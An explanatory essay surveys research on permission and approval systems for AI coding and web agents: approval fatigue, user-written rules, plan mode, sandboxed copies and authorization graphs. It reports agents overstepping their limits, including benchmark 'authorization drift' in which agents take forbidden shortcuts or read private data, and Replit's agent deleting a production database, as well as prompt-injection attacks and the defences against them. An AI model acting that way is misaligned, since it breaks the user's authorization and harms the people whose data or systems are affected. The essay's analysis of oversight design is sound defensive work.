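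The argument rules out a complete record but not a useful partial one. A record can permit what the owner has already approved and refuse everything else, which is safe though inconvenient. Wang, Li and Tian suggest that software look for ambiguities before the work starts, while the user is still thinking about the task. It could ask "May I change the live site?" at that stage, but not the question about the chat window.

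According to the paper, automatic checking can't rely on more capable models to work out what the user wants from the request, because the missing information is in her head. A model might learn from her earlier choices, but it would still make mistakes. The paper cites a system called AutoPermissions that predicts users' decisions with 85.1% accuracy, which would mean about 30 wrong predictions in 200 actions.

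They also give two weaker arguments for leaving the judgment to people. The first is that none of the deployed systems they surveyed in April left it to a model. But four months later, Anthropic made a model's judgment the default in Claude Code, although the model works alongside fixed rules and can hand decisions back to the user. The second is that people express their own wishes more reliably than a model can infer them, which depends on what people do when software asks them.

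### What users do when software asks them

Users of Claude Code approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's first published count and 97% in its August figures. A high approval rate isn't necessarily a fault, because most prompts concern safe commands. The test with planted dangerous commands is better evidence, because it shows how the performance of 1,053 paid testers changed during a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the shop's owner had to approve 200 actions, she would make three quarters of her decisions in that later period. She might do better than the testers, because they had none of their own work at stake and Anthropic was making the case for its own checker.

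A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, that click applies permanently to that command in that project. Permissions therefore accumulate, and Wang, Li and Tian found only two systems with any way to reduce them. They trace the deletion of a production database by Replit's coding agent in July 2025 to settings that gave the agent write access to live systems during development work.

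In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. The survey relied on volunteers' own accounts, and people may be reluctant to admit carelessness, so the true share could be higher.

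Fatigue is only part of the explanation. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit or a need to keep work moving rather than growing trust. The prompt may also give too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever the script contains.

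### Rules that people write for themselves

If people approve too much in the moment, it seems sensible to have them decide beforehand what to allow. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assigned tasks, and seven, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

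One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and passed the rest, including all seven that went too far, to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and opening private information.

| | Decided every action | Model decided some | Wrote rules first |
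|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The group with rules did worst because its members put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. The 16 "never" rules blocked 31 actions, as intended. No task that day required private information, so choosing "never" for that category would not have interfered with any task, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

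The study doesn't explain why people approved more after writing rules. Perhaps they felt that the rules were protecting them. Some of the extra participants in that group also joined after random assignment had ended. And someone who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it, although nobody had asked the assistant to buy it. Even so, the result counts against the idea that people only need a chance to express their wishes in advance, and a rule that requires the assistant to ask still leaves the decision to the same tired person.

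### Agents that go too far on their own

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the owner a reason to be cautious about trusting a capable agent and dropping most of the limits. The paper uses "authorization drift" to mean that an agent exceeds its permissions while pursuing the user's goal, with no attacker involved. In the opening example, a user asks for a follow-up email and supplies the contact's details. The agent also searches private sales records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

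Their benchmark has 648 tasks in seven fields, such as finance and cloud computing. Each offers a permitted route that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that the agent has no permission to use. Tool results contain remarks that make the shortcut seem natural, but no instruction to take it. Code detects drift by comparing each call with a list of forbidden ones, and a model judges whether the agent completed the task. Thirteen models took part, including these:

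| Model | Tasks completed | Runs with drift | Completed without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 93% | 61% | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 63% | 17% | 53% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 27% | 3% | 25% |

The models that completed the most tasks also drifted the most. Drifting was usually unnecessary, since at least one run succeeded without it on 86% of the tasks. The weakest models stayed within bounds mainly because they did little.

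These rates don't describe ordinary use, because Cao and colleagues kept a task only if two trial models took a forbidden shortcut in at least two of eight runs. Qwen3.6-35B was one of those trial models, so its position at the top may partly reflect how the researchers chose the tasks. When a person checked 20 of the tasks, the permitted route was workable in only 70% of them. The comparison between models is more informative than any single rate, and it suggests that greater capability alone is unlikely to stop overreach.

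Drift also changed during a run. Agents tended to read too much in the first half and expand the task in the second. The website agent might start by reading customers' orders to find out why search is slow, and end by redesigning the product page.

Giving the agent a plan did not solve the problem. In one arrangement, where a planner wrote the steps and an executor carried them out, Qwen3.6-35B drifted in 8% of runs, down from 61%. But among runs without drift, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%, so much of the apparent safety came from agents that no longer finished the work.

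### AgentDyn: what defences lose on changing tasks

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same loss for defences against prompt injection. It points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. On the rest, a defence can do well by holding the agent to its first plan, as CaMeL does.

Their benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require replanning. An average task takes seven steps across three applications, with 33 tools available. The agent also meets instructions it should follow, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. The site may then email a one-time code, so a shopping agent needs to read mail. Combining the tasks with 28 attacks gives 560 tests. The table shows results for two models, with completion rates from runs without attacks.

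| Defence | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Pro: tasks completed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% | 52% | 21% |
| Tool list chosen at the start | 8% | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 7% | 2% | 25% | 2% |
| DRIFT | 30% | 1% | 37% | 1% |

The defence that chose a tool list at the start removed tools that seemed irrelevant to the request, including some the agent needed later. Progent can update its permissions, but with so many tools it often set them wrongly, and the mistakes accumulated until almost nothing useful remained. DRIFT also starts with a plan, but a model can approve departures from it, which preserved more of the work. CaMeL's score of zero successful attacks means little here because, as *ActGov* (2026) notes, blocking every action achieves the same.

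Li and colleagues made the test harsher than real use by telling agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because the agents kept stopping to ask. This removed the most obvious way to amend a record, so the results show how badly a record performs when nobody can change it. A system that could ask the user might recover much of the loss. AuthGraph, which lets the plan grow within a fixed list of tools, recovered most of it without asking.

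### Amending one part of the record

A user can change a record safely if the change goes through the same out-of-band channel as the original. It is harder to decide how much of the old record should stay in force. If the user approves a larger server, she shouldn't have to approve everything else again. But if she forbids work on the live database, any later permission that relied on that work should lapse.

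*Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, ACG, that stores each permission, verified fact and consequence as a point in a graph, with arrows to whatever depends on it. Every point has a version number. When a point changes, the system rechecks only the points that depend on it.

In their example, a user books flights for passengers A and B and allows up to $100 for B's ticket. The payment depends on the current fare and on that limit. Code authorizes it only if three conditions hold, each with the value 1 or 0:

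```
authorized = up to date × within the limit × limit authorized by the user
```

At a fare of $80, all three are 1. The user then moves B's trip to another day, which raises the fare to $120. The system recomputes the outdated payment and finds it above the limit, so the result is now 0. It asks the user whether to raise B's limit, shows the $20 excess, and leaves A's booking alone. If a business rule forbids the booking, the system blocks it even if the user approves it.

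Some consequences need separate approval. If the user pays a $348 fare with a $500 certificate that gives no change, she loses $152. Approving the payment doesn't count as accepting that loss, so the system requests her approval for it separately. If the amount changes, the earlier approval no longer applies.

The researchers tested ACG with three models on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Without a checker, the agents made an unauthorized or otherwise improper change in 75 of the 492 runs. That number fell to between 41 and 45 with each of three other checkers, including Progent, and to 8 with ACG. On the airline tasks, the share completed safely rose with ACG from 60% to 80% for one model, from 50% to 64% for another, and from 50% to 72% for the third.

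A second test counted how many questions the user had to answer. With at most four answers, ACG safely completed 91.7% of the cases. A version that discarded all permissions after any change completed 37.5%, because it used up the answers on things the user had already settled. A version that reused old approvals without checking whether they still applied needed fewer answers but led to 702 unsafe cases. The researchers built this test to isolate the mechanism, and its simulated answers were always in the right form.

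ACG would help less with the website. Its developers write down in advance what each tool needs, which facts matter and which consequences require approval. An airline can do that because changing a ticket follows known rules, but nobody has a similar list of everything that depends on a shop's chat window. The main test also used another model as the user, so it did not show what happens when an owner tires of questions.

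Most agent software has no good way to receive such changes. *Revisable by Design* (2026) finds that common systems let an agent pause for approval but don't let a user revise the task while the agent is working. *Plover* (2026), a design for agents that operate a screen, keeps completed steps as fixed history and lets the user edit the remaining steps. That would let the owner cross out "remove chat window" while the agent is adding the index.

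### Plan approval in coding agents

Coding agents already offer something close to an amended record. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent investigates without changing anything and then presents a plan. The website's owner would therefore decide after the agent has found the missing index, when she can judge the fix. Users seem to take these decisions seriously. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

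Planning after exploring also helps the agent. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agents completed significantly more of their subgoals when they revised their plans after exploring, although the revised plans matched human plans less closely.

However, the approved plan appears to be advisory. Happier's *session modes*, documentation for a third-party program that runs Claude Code, explains that the session returns to its normal working mode after the user approves a plan. The user can also switch off all permission checks when approving the plan. Anthropic's description of how Claude Code evaluates a tool call covers permission rules, the session's mode and a function that developers can supply, but does not mention comparing the call with the plan. If the owner approves a plan to add an index and the agent also removes the chat window, only the ordinary checks could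 block the removal.

Agents don't reliably follow such guidance. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four models and eight variations of a plan. A standard plan helped the agents fix more bugs, and periodic reminders helped them stick to it, but they did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined the written instructions that software projects keep for agents. Across 2,053 instructions that the researchers could check against real code changes, agents complied 59.8% of the time on average. They always followed some instructions and never followed others.

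So users look most carefully at a document that software doesn't enforce. Turning the plan into a record would let software enforce it. Code could extract the files, the database change and the commands from the approved plan, show them to the owner on a trusted screen, and refuse anything else until she approves a new version. The agent would still have drafted the plan after reading outside data, as a shopping agent drafts its own mandate, so the owner would have to catch any step an attacker had added.

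### Smaller records for subtasks and subagents

The owner can also divide the work. One agent investigates with permission only to read, another edits the code, and a third publishes the result. If *R* is the record for the whole job, each agent gets a smaller record inside it:

```
R(investigate) ⊆ R      R(edit) ⊆ R      R(publish) ⊆ R
```

An injected instruction in a log file then reaches an agent that can't change anything. CapScope's separate permissions stopped most attacks of this kind. The smaller records can also be written later, since nobody has to decide what the editing agent may change until the investigation is complete.

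The main agent may still pass a second agent an instruction that the user never gave. The instruction looks like the user's own words to the second agent. Claude Code's auto mode therefore checks the work when the main agent delegates it, while the user's real request is still visible. It checks again when the results come back, in case the second agent read something malicious, but this later check only adds a warning.

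Nested records limit damage, but they don't solve the original problem. If *R* doesn't allow a new index, none of the smaller records can allow it either. The owner must make *R* broad at the start or amend it later.

### Fewer checks, in better places

Most of the 200 actions in the website job are harmless or easy to reverse, and checking fewer of them reduces false refusals. In the table, the error rate stays at 2% and only the number of checks changes. The second row uses the share of actions that OpenAI's Codex sends to its reviewer, about 7%.

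| What the checker examines | Checks | Expected wrong blocks | Jobs with no wrong block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 200 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Requests to leave a sandbox | 14 | 0.3 | 75% |
| Five irreversible actions | 5 | 0.1 | 90% |
| The finished change, once | 1 | 0.02 | 98% |

Strict rules for irreversible actions suit the owner well. She may not know what will make the site faster, but she knows that the agent must not delete customer records, email customers or cancel the hosting contract. Claude Code supports prohibitions like these. According to Anthropic's documentation, a rule that denies a tool applies in every mode, even the one that bypasses other checks. People already supervise some tasks more closely than others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but approves actions himself when Claude reviews a colleague's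 code.

Someone has to decide which actions are irreversible, and software sometimes gets this wrong. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences. With a "never" rule for a given kind of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Reversible actions can do harm too. The owner can restore a broken checkout page, but not the sales she lost in the meantime. This approach also does nothing about the most common kind of drift, reading too much, because reading changes nothing and looks harmless.

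The last option is to let the agent work freely on a copy of the site, where it can add indexes, delete tables and break the checkout page without affecting customers. When it finishes, ordinary code lists the differences between the copy and the original, and the owner approves that list. Code can then apply exactly those changes to the live site, as with a saved Terraform plan. The investigation is over before the owner writes the record, so the open-ended task has become a fixed one.

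A check at the exit also comes at a moment when people pay attention. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, many developers reviewed finished code carefully but approved commands without a close look. More than half of the answers about what would make them grant more autonomy were requests for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible, and a copy provides all three. But reviewing a large change is harder than reviewing a command, so the 2% error rate in the table's last row is probably too low.

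The copy has to be realistic enough to show the problem and isolated enough to be safe, and these aims conflict. If the site is slow only when thousands of people visit, a copy with no visitors will seem fast. If the search is slow only with the real reviews, the copy needs customer data, and the agent must have no way to send that data out. Anthropic says that sandboxes are safe but take effort to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and any access to the network breaks the isolation. The owner could let the agent read timing measurements from the live site through a tool that returns only numbers. The agent could then find the missing index, test it on the copy and submit a one-line change for her approval. It could also measure the delay from the chat window, but she and the marketing team would still decide whether to keep the window.
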